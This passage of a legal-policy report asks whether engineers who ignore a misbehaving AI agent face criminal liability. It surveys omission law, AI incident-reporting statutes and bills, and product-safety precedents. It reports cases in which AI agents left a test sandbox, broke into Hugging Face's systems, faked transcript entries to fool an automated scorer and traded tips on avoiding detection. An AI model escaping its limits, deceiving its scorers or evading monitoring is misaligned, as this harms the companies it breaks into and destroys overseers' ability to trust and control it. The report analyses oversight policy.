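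The obstruction charge came closer to punishing silence. Sullivan's lawyers argued that the jury might have convicted him simply for withholding information that he had no personal duty to give the FTC. The Ninth Circuit chose not to decide whether that would be a crime. It held that the jury must also have found that he caused Uber to withhold the information, and Uber accepted that it had a duty to disclose it. An AI company's employee could likewise be convicted if she deliberately kept her employer from telling a federal agency something it was legally required to disclose. But she would have to know that an investigation was already under way and be trying to obstruct it. An engineer who sees an agent misbehaving at two in the morning and goes back to bed is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

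### The sentence Cruise left out

The Cruise case is closer in one respect because the danger came from an autonomous machine. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, and it then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

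Federal rules required Cruise to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, staff met the agency by video call the next morning and gave a summary that did not mention the dragging. They tried to show footage of the crash, but a technical fault kept the crucial part from playing. Cruise gave the agency the full video that day, but the written report it filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, as did a further report ten days after the crash.

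Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted this and agreed to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. The government agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise kept to the terms for three years. The employees Cruise had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

The criminal charge against Cruise was for its report of the crash, not for the dragging. The charge also depended on a requirement that Cruise describe what happened before, during and after the crash, because that requirement made the report false when it left out the dragging. If the company had been under no duty to report and had said nothing, there would have been no document to falsify. The misprision case against Sullivan would also have failed if he had read the hackers' email and ignored it. The prosecutions therefore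 give little support to the idea that existing law punishes people who know about a danger and keep quiet.

### Where a duty to act comes from

The remaining option is to prosecute the engineer for the harm itself, treating her failure to act as an act. This works only if she had a legal duty to prevent the harm. The usual starting point in the United States is *Jones v. United States*, a 1962 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A ten-month-old boy had died of neglect in the home of Mary Jones, a family friend who could afford to feed him and get him medical care. The jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter. The evidence conflicted on whether the boy's mother was paying Jones to look after him and whether the mother was living there too. The appeals court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they could convict only if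 they found that Jones had a legal duty to the boy.

The court listed four sources of such a duty, and other courts recognise a fifth. The engineer's position varies between them:

- Statute: a law requires the person to act. The AI reporting laws are the obvious candidates, though they mainly impose duties on companies.
- Contract: the person has agreed to do the job. Watching the agent is what the engineer is paid for that night.
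- Relationship: a parent must care for a child, for example. Nothing comparable connects the engineer to the company whose passwords the agent copies.
- Assumed care: the person takes charge of someone helpless and shuts out other help. There may be a loose parallel if the engineer tells her colleagues "I've got this" and they all log off.
- Creating the danger: the person started the chain of events that now threatens someone.

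A contract can create a duty to people who did not sign it. In *R v Pittwood*, an English case from 1902, a railway company employed a man to close the gate at a level crossing whenever a train was due. He left it open and went to lunch, and a train killed a man crossing in a hay cart. The gatekeeper argued that he owed a duty only to the railway company, but the court convicted him of manslaughter. The engineer could expect a similar answer if she argued she owed a duty only to her employer.

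The closest modern example is probably a 2018 case in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian. According to Just Security, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her job, much like the engineer's, was to watch an autonomous system and step in. However, she did not know that the car was about to hit anyone, and prosecutors could rely on her carelessness because somebody had died.

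### Launching an agent and dropping a cigarette

*R v Miller* (1983) is the leading English case on creating a danger. James Miller was squatting in a house in Birmingham when he fell asleep on a mattress with a lit cigarette. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. He had started the fire by accident, but the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, realised it, and failed to take steps within his power to deal with it, when calling the fire brigade would have been enough.

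The highest court in Massachusetts took a similar approach in *Commonwealth v. Levesque* in 2002. A homeless couple had accidentally knocked over a candle in an abandoned warehouse and left without reporting the fire, which killed six firefighters. The court allowed manslaughter charges to go ahead, because people who create a serious risk have a duty to take reasonable steps to reduce it, and reporting the fire would have been one.

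Launching an agent looks like creating a danger in Miller's sense. Even if the launch was innocent, as Miller's cigarette was, the duty to act would arise once the person realises that the agent is doing harm and can end the run or call someone who can. A defence lawyer would reply that an agent, unlike a cigarette, chooses its own actions, such as how to get into somebody else's server. That would be a good argument if the agent were a human adult, since courts often treat another person's free choice as breaking the chain of causation, but it seems weaker for software that the law doesn't regard as a person. The owner of a dangerous dog, for instance, usually cannot escape blame by arguing that the dog decided to bite.

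A better defence is that the prosecution has charged the wrong person. Miller dropped his own cigarette, but the on-call engineer may have taken over a run that a colleague started, on a network that another team built. In *R v Evans* in 2009, the English Court of Appeal extended the duty to someone who had only contributed to a life-threatening situation, so several of these people might owe it. A colleague from another department who only saw the alert would not. If the engineer had no part in creating the danger, the prosecution would have to rely on her contract instead.

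Besides a duty to act, a prosecutor needs a crime that the person can commit by failing to act. Miller was guilty of arson because arson covers anyone who recklessly destroys property by fire. If an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line while its operator watches, a charge of reckless property damage might work in the same way. But hacking law requires intent, and the engineer's indifference is not intent, even if the engineer had a duty to act. Under English law, changing the contents of a computer is also not criminal damage unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. Miller's rule is therefore least useful for the kind of harm that AI agents did in 2026, which was mostly getting into systems and reading or copying data.

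Proving recklessness can be difficult even when people die. According to Just Security, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in one of its Pintos, alleging that executives had known about a flaw in the fuel tank and ignored it to save money. The jury acquitted. Marjorie Knoller was convicted after her dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco. There had been about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. She also kept walking them unmuzzled through her building, so the case against her did not depend on inaction alone.

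### Who is caught

In the table, the bystander learns what the agent is doing but has no responsibility for it. The operator has the job of running or watching the agent and can stop it. Both know that the agent has broken into another company's systems and do nothing.

| Offence | What is missing | Knowing bystander | Knowing operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hacking | Intent to break in, and an act that causes it | Not caught | Not caught, unless she deliberately helps the agent continue |
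| Aiding and abetting | Another person's crime, and help meant to further it | Not caught | Not caught |
| Misprision of felony | A felony committed by a person, and an act of concealment | Not caught | Not caught |
| Obstruction or false records | An attempt to mislead or obstruct an investigation | Not caught | Not caught, unless she lies or deliberately makes her company withhold what it must disclose |
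| Homicide or property damage by omission | A death or physical damage, and a legal duty to prevent it | Not caught | Possibly caught if such harm follows and she was reckless |

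## What AI laws and bills require, and how they punish failure

Some governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would go further. These measures mostly put the duty on the company and punish failure with financial penalties. None of the main ones would make it a crime for an engineer to ignore an alert about a misbehaving agent and tell nobody. Two federal bills contain criminal penalties, but one punishes people for defying a government order and the other punishes them for hacking by their agents.

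### Why state laws may have missed the Hugging Face break-in

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, it requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and say whether it involved internal use of a model.

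A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The engineer faces no penalty. She can report the incident to the Office herself, as any member of the public can, but she doesn't have to.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum civil penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, all three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. There are four categories:

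- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
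- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which rules out the first three. Arnold and Llerena divide the fourth into separate tests, and the incident has to pass all of them.

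They thought in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have been using every means available to solve the task, and nothing public at the time showed that they had tried to hide what they did. The case for deception is stronger now that the faked transcript entries and the agents' tips on avoiding detection have been revealed. However, the fakes were apparently meant for an automated scorer, and a court might not accept that fooling a scorer subverts the developer's "controls or monitoring".

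The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI much. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It also says the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which overlooks the fourth category. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, which excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of practice targets and, as far as anyone knows, did not plan for an attack on a real company.

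The hardest requirement to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Agents that can hack on their own are more dangerous than agents that can't, but most improvements in AI make models more dangerous in some way, and stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people. OpenAI could therefore argue in good faith that it had nothing to report.

Arnold and Llerena object to this because a company often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or what the incident implies about future risk, until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to supply that information. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or that reveal a safety failure, whether or not anyone has been hurt. They would also let an agency adjust the list over time.

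The problem would be worse in a criminal statute. If a legislature made it a crime to "knowingly" fail to report a critical safety incident and kept the current definition, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the engineer knew the agent was deceiving her company, knew that the evaluation wasn't designed to make it do so, and knew that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Hardly anyone responding to an incident in the middle of the night could know all of this.

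Outsiders also can't easily find out how California responded to the incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office doesn't have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this doesn't establish whether it filed a report with the Office. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but that the work isn't finished.

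### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 adds deadlines that range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

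Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. A company can therefore be fined even if its staff carelessly overlooked what they had to report. The Act does not make the engineer personally liable.

OpenAI's report to the Commission about the German wiki suggests that the European rules may lead companies to report incidents that California's rules would miss, although OpenAI could have sent it out of caution. American officials might even learn about an American company's incident from the Commission. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

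### Federal bills that would require reports

Three bills in the House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), written by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would send reports to the Commerce Department. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, with Moran as a co-sponsor, would send them to the Department of Homeland Security. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the break-in.

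| Bill | What the company must report | Deadline | Largest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight or get unauthorised access, theft of model weights, certain dangerous capabilities, and near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing | $2 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million | 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
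| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer or loss of control, even if no harm results, and some incidents that do cause harm | 72 hours | $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and criminal penalties if the violation is wilful |

The two bills that Moran supports set slightly different knowledge requirements. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the seven days start when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. Under the Kill Switch Act, the 15 days start when the company "becomes aware" of the incident. The first is a little stricter because a company that has good evidence, and believes it, can't wait until it is certain. But neither bill covers a company that fails to notice an incident, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report between April, when its models first broke into a real system,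 and July, when it read the transcripts.

Neither bill says whose knowledge counts as the company's. This would have mattered at OpenAI, where a team saw agents on the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident apparently didn't know about the agents' message board. If the team's knowledge had counted as the company's, and the Commerce Department had already designated the model as covered, the AI Incident Reporting Act would have required a report by about 2 June, more than five weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

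OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its testing was exempt under that bill. The exemption covers behaviour only if an evaluation was designed to elicit it, the model isn't in production, and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in deployment. The Kill Switch Act's exemption is much broader. It covers anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could include the whole Hugging Face break-in. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. But OpenAI could still argue that the break-in happened during "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) presents the incident as evidence that the bill is needed, but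 the bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would also bar anyone from using a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Prosecutors who obtained the same facts independently could still use them. This is presumably meant to make companies more willing to report. But the protection is for the developer, so it doesn't clearly extend to an engineer whose mistakes the report describes. It might also prevent a prosecution like the one against Cruise, which depended on the company's own misleading crash report.

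Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department follow up on reports by issuing subpoenas, inspecting records and demanding missing material. The FRONTIER Act would provide no investigative powers, and its reports would need to include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It would also override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. Its sponsors shortened the reporting deadline, which was 15 days in an earlier draft. That draft set a civil penalty of $1 million for each failure to report or other violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

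### An off switch that nobody has to press

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would make rules requiring large AI companies to maintain the technical means to cut off users, halt a model or shut it down. The bill would not directly require a company to stop a misbehaving agent. A company is covered if it earns at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and if it offers those systems to outside customers.

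Besides imposing a duty to act, the bill lets the department issue an emergency order once it determines that a covered incident has occurred. The order can require the company to respond in proportion, up to a full shutdown. The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but must comply in the meantime. It must also preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators work out who knew what. Companies that violate this part of the bill face the $20 million daily penalty.

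Under the bill as written, the engineer could therefore have a working off switch, know that she ought to use it, and leave the agent running without putting her company in breach. The department might not hear about the incident for another 15 days. Its rules could fill some of this gap, because the department would have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing or suspending a model, when there is evidence of a credible risk. Even then, the penalties would be civil and would fall on the company. The department would have to consider the company's degree of fault and any good-faith efforts to comply when setting the amount.

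The FRONTIER Act's shutdown power is narrower and harsher. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including one a company uses only internally, after finding in writing that catastrophic risk is imminent. The bill uses the same threshold for catastrophe as the state laws, so an agent quietly copying passwords would be unlikely to qualify. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could face criminal charges. This is a kind of failure-to-stop offence, but it applies only after the government has found the danger and told the company to stop. An engineer who keeps quiet about the danger commits no crime under this provision, even though the silence makes an order less likely.

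A fourth bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, wouldn't create a duty to report or to stop an agent. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* explains that the bill would give the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for using agents securely. Most companies could ignore the standards, though the bill would push federal contractors to comply. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Agents faked some of the entries in OpenAI's transcripts, so if companies adopted the standards, prosecutors would find it easier to show what an employee could have seen.

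### The Senate hearing and the Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators considered criminal liability more directly on 30 September, when Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, said criminal law has a role, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he said hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He suggested using consumer protection and negligence law as well, and encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, complained that companies had no general duty to report rogue models and that there was no universal off switch.

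Hawley compared AI agents to other products, arguing that if a company recklessly makes an agent that shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. The day before, he had announced that he would introduce a bill to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill.

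The bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes two routes to criminal and civil liability:

- An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer is liable if it fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.

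The wording for operators is puzzling because recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, and here it seems to describe the agent's. Roll Call's summary of Hawley's plan refers to reckless deployment by users, which suggests that the operator only has to disregard a serious risk. In a case against OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue in June, prosecutors would probably lose if they had to prove that the staff knew damage was coming. They would have a chance if they only had to prove recklessness, assuming that an individual employee counts as an operator.

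The standard for developers is clearer and much stricter than current hacking law. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and there would rarely be any dispute that a company testing how well its agents can hack should have known. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

Murphy said that executives could even go to prison if their products cause damage, according to 葉. But they would be punished for the hacking, whether or not they reported it. A developer with poor safeguards could be guilty even if it reported a break-in within the hour. This part of the bill would not apply to a developer that had reasonable safeguards but discovered a break-in and told nobody.

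### Florida's proposal

On 8 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed making companies criminally liable if an AI system they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* adds that the proposal would cover any company with practical control over the system's design, training or safety settings. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and a court-appointed monitor. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* also mentions suspension from operating in the state.

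Uthmeier's main examples are cases of misuse, such as a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that the accused gunman allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan. It is less clear how the proposal would apply to an agent that breaks into a server on its own, since there may be no crime for it to have taken part in.

Uthmeier's office didn't release a full bill or specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). In WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), he acknowledges that you "can’t lock up a company behind bars" and asks how aware executives were of their chatbots' behaviour, but the penalties he has described are for companies.

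Nair (2026), in *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*, reports that companies would also face criminal and civil liability for failing to address "known loopholes". The article's byline, "Forkast mind", suggests that an AI system may have written it, so this detail needs confirming. If it is right, Florida would come closer than the federal bills to punishing a company for knowing about a danger and doing nothing. The company would have to fix the loophole but not to report it, and an employee who knew about it would not be liable.

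### Prospects as of December 2026

None of the federal bills had become law by early December. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass his bill "this year", according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as still in committee. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

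Each of the main federal bills has both Republican and Democratic sponsors. The larger obstacle this autumn was the White House, which, Stanciuc reported in October, would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. The day before Hawley's hearing, it announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed the need to keep up with China, though Ashley Moody of Florida asked witnesses about incident reporting. A reporting duty with civil penalties would mostly extend the one companies already have in California, so it looks easier to pass than the Hawley–Murphy bill.

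In Florida, Uthmeier's office planned to draft the proposed legislation with state lawmakers before their next session, according to The Florida Channel's *9/8/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026). New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect on 1 January unless Congress overrides it first.

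## Industries in which failing to report a danger is a crime

In some American industries, it is already a crime to know about a danger and not report it. An executive who imports dehumidifiers can go to prison for failing to report a model that catches fire, as can a site foreman for failing to report a chemical spill. The law is less strict about silence in the car and nuclear industries. An individual generally commits a crime over a car defect only by misleading the government, and the main penalty for an individual at a nuclear plant is civil. Banks and airlines also have reporting duties, but the four duties in the table all concern physical danger.

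| | Consumer products | Motor vehicles | Nuclear components | Hazardous releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | TREAD Act, 49 U.S.C. § 30170 | Energy Reorganization Act, section 206, and 10 CFR Part 21 | CERCLA, section 103 |
| Who owes the duty | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Manufacturers | Directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, run or supply nuclear facilities | The person in charge of the facility or vessel |
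| Trigger | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that a product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | For the report, a safety defect. For the crime, a defect that has already killed or seriously injured someone | Information reasonably indicating a defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard | A release at or above a listed quantity |
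| Deadline | 24 hours, after an investigation of up to 10 working days | Five working days after the manufacturer determines that there is a safety defect | Two days after the officer learns of it, following an evaluation of up to 60 days | Immediately |
| State of mind | Knowing and wilful | Specific intent to mislead the government | Knowing and conscious for the civil penalty, wilful for a crime | Knowledge of the release |
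| Maximum penalty for an individual | Criminal: 5 years in prison | Criminal: 15 years, but only for deceit. Silence alone is a civil matter | Civil under section 206: more than $300,000 a day. Criminal for wilfully breaking the Part 21 rules: 2 years | Criminal: 3 years, or 5 for a repeat offence |
| Safe harbour | No duty if the company knows that the regulator is adequately informed | No prosecution under this section if the person did not know that a fatal or serious accident would result and corrects the report in a reasonable time | No duty if the person knows that the regulator is adequately informed | Prosecutors cannot use the report against the person who made it, unless that person lied |

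### How the four duties work

Under the U.S. Code, a company must report a consumer product defect that "could create a substantial product hazard", even if nobody has been hurt. Whether a defect meets that standard can depend on its pattern, the number of units sold and the severity of the risk, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). A company that isn't sure can investigate, but the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), presumes that ten working days are enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025). CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report."

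Until 2008, prosecutors could charge only people who broke the rules after the CPSC had sent them a notice of noncompliance, and the maximum sentence was one year. Bennett & Bennett's *Criminal Liability Under the CPSIA* compares the old text with the new, in which Congress dropped the notice requirement and raised the maximum to five years. Prosecutors can now charge people for failing to report a danger that the government doesn't know about. The FRONTIER Act's shutdown provision is closer to the old law, because it applies only after the government has told a company to act.

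The U.S. Code's *Criminal penalties* (2021) extends the offence to any director, officer or agent (a human representative) who knowingly and wilfully "authorizes, orders, or performs" the violation. That clearly covers a chief executive who decides not to report. It is less clear whether it covers the on-call engineer, who could argue that the duty to report belonged to her company and that she neither made its decision nor carried it out.

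The chemical law is a better fit for her. Section 103 of CERCLA, the 1980 law known as Superfund, requires the "person in charge" of a facility to call the National Response Center as soon as they know of a large enough release. In *United States v. Carr* in 1989, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a maintenance foreman at Fort Drum, an army base in New York, who had workers dump old cans of paint into a pit and did not report it. He argued that he was too junior to be in charge, but the court said the law is meant to cover anyone whose control of a site puts them in a position to detect and stop a release. Carr had ordered the dumping himself, though, so the case did not involve someone who merely knew of a release and failed to report it.

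CERCLA also avoids arguments over how much danger requires a report, because the Environmental Protection Agency lists a reportable quantity for each substance, such as 10 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of ammonia. Another appeals court held in *United States v. Buckley* (1991) that the defendant must know about the release but need not know that it is hazardous or that the law requires a report. If someone does report a release, prosecutors cannot use the report, or anything they learn by following it up, in a criminal case against that person, except to prove a lie.

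Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after a series of deaths involving Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. The U.S. Code labels the Act's offence "falsifying or withholding information", but the offence is narrower than that label. A prosecutor must prove a violation of the general federal law on false statements, which covers lies and schemes to conceal. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant specifically intended to mislead the Transportation Secretary about a defect that had already caused death or serious injury. An employee who knows about a deadly defect and files nothing would therefore be difficult to charge.

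The safe harbour protects people who correct a false or missing report within a reasonable time, provided they didn't know the violation would lead to a serious accident. Federal regulations set the time at 30 days. Under *49 U.S.C. § 30170*, the Attorney General can bring a case only if the Transportation Secretary asks for one, so a regulator that wants to preserve its relationship with car makers can prevent a prosecution. In 2015, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle federal criminal charges after hiding an ignition-switch defect linked to more than 100 deaths. Prosecutors charged the company under general laws on false statements and wire fraud, and charged no employees.

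The nuclear law puts the duty directly on directors and "responsible officers", but the only penalty for them under section 206 is civil. Wilful breaches of most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 21 rules, however, are offences under the Atomic Energy Act. The rules also set out how information about a defect must reach an officer, which the other three laws mostly do not. Once somebody documents a possible defect, the firm normally has 60 days to evaluate it. If the defect is real, staff must tell a responsible officer within five working days, and the officer must notify the Commission within two days. A written report is due within 30 days.

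### The Gree dehumidifiers

The closest precedent for punishing individuals who knew about a danger and didn't report it is the case of two California businessmen, Charley Loh and Simon Chu. Loh was chief executive of Gree USA and Chu was its chief administrative officer. They also owned part of the company, which sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent, Gree Zhuhai. Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021), which the Gree companies agreed to when they settled with prosecutors, gives the most detailed account of what the two men knew. Loh and Chu were not parties to it and went to trial, where the jury heard much of the same evidence.

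On 26 July 2012, Loh saw a video of one of the dehumidifiers burning. He sent it to a manager at another Gree company the same day, marked the email "urgent", and wrote that this was the third report of a Gree appliance catching fire since about June. He already knew that the law required Gree to tell the CPSC immediately about a dangerous defect. In early September, Gree USA tested dehumidifiers from its warehouse, and Loh told the manager that "the units all can catch the fire". He said he planned to inform the CPSC.

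Instead, he spent the rest of the month bargaining over who would pay. On 10 September, he wrote to the head of Gree Zhuhai that headquarters had told him not to report. He warned her that anyone who withheld such information could face criminal prosecution, and said he would go to the CPSC within days unless he received clear instructions. She did not reply.

On 19 September, managers and engineers from both sides met at Gree USA's offices and agreed to record the conversation. The visitors confirmed that the compressors could overheat and that the plastic around them did not meet the flame-resistance standard set by UL, a product-testing organisation. They asked for a delay of six to nine months, arguing that a recall would hurt sales less by then and that cold weather would prevent most fires until then. Loh replied that the defects were very significant but did not insist on reporting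 them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), Loh and Chu agreed at this meeting to "handle it cold".

Loh threatened to report two more times but did not. New complaints of fires arrived in October, despite the cooler weather. On 6 November, he received an outside laboratory's report that the compressors could reach extreme temperatures. By the end of that month, a lawyer had advised him to report the fires immediately. In January the company's insurer suggested reporting them and issuing a recall, but Gree USA kept selling the products.

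The companies first reported to the CPSC on 14 March 2013, almost six months after the September meeting and nearly eight months after Loh saw the video. They mentioned the fires but not the defects that caused them. On 23 April, Chu received another test report showing that the plastic failed the UL standard. A week later, the companies sent the CPSC a fuller report, in which they said the dehumidifiers met the standard and were "safe for use as intended". Loh and Chu's two companies sold 285,596 defective dehumidifiers between January and April 2013. They stopped selling them in June, and the recall of about 2.2 million machines followed in September. The two men later received bonuses of more than $6 million for their work on the dehumidifiers.

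The recalled machines have since been linked to more than 450 fires and $19 million in property damage. The prosecution's memorandum also associates the dehumidifiers with house fires that killed a married couple and an elderly woman. The woman had bought hers in about 2011 and died in 2019, six years after the recall.

Prosecutors indicted Loh and Chu in March 2019. On 16 November 2023, after a six-day trial, the jury convicted both of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and of failing to report, and acquitted both of wire fraud. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison and the defence asked for probation. On 16 June 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40, with three years of supervised release and fines of $5,000 and $12,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.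 Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025) reports that she said the two men had cared more about their finances and reputations than about the danger to customers.

Loh's lawyer complained that Gree Zhuhai had pushed for the delay and then got a deal, while only the Americans went to prison. He had a point about the delay. Gree Zhuhai and two related companies had reached a $91 million settlement, and none of the Chinese executives stood trial. A prosecutor replied that prosecuting people living in China was practically impossible.

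Sources disagree about whether both men appealed. Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that both appealed to the Ninth Circuit, while the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025) says that only one did. Capriel's *Landmark Product Safety Conviction Faces 9th Circ. Appeal* (2025) confirms that Chu, who received the 38-month sentence, appealed. Anyone relying on the convictions should check how the appeal ended.

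### How far the precedent goes

The failure-to-report charge against Loh and Chu in the Gree case did not require an act of concealment, unlike the misprision charge against Uber's security chief. In principle, a jury could convict an executive who knew about the defect and the duty to report it but did nothing.

Loh and Chu did much more than fail to report, however. They kept selling the product, and according to prosecutors they called what they were doing a "cover up" in their own messages. They had also received a lawyer's advice and had money at stake. The judge refused to treat Chu as a minor participant partly because he owned a third of the company and profited from the delay. Prosecutors would have much less reason to charge a salaried on-call engineer who had seen an ambiguous alert.

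The length of the sentences also depended on the fraud. Arnold & Porter explains that the federal sentencing guidelines have a separate rule for breaches of product safety law, with a low starting point and no increase for the value of sales. Judge Fischer used the fraud guideline instead because the jury had convicted the men of conspiring to defraud the CPSC. That guideline raised the offense level by 20 for a loss between $9.5 million and $25 million. Without the fraud, the same failure to report would probably have led to a far shorter sentence, and perhaps to no prison time.

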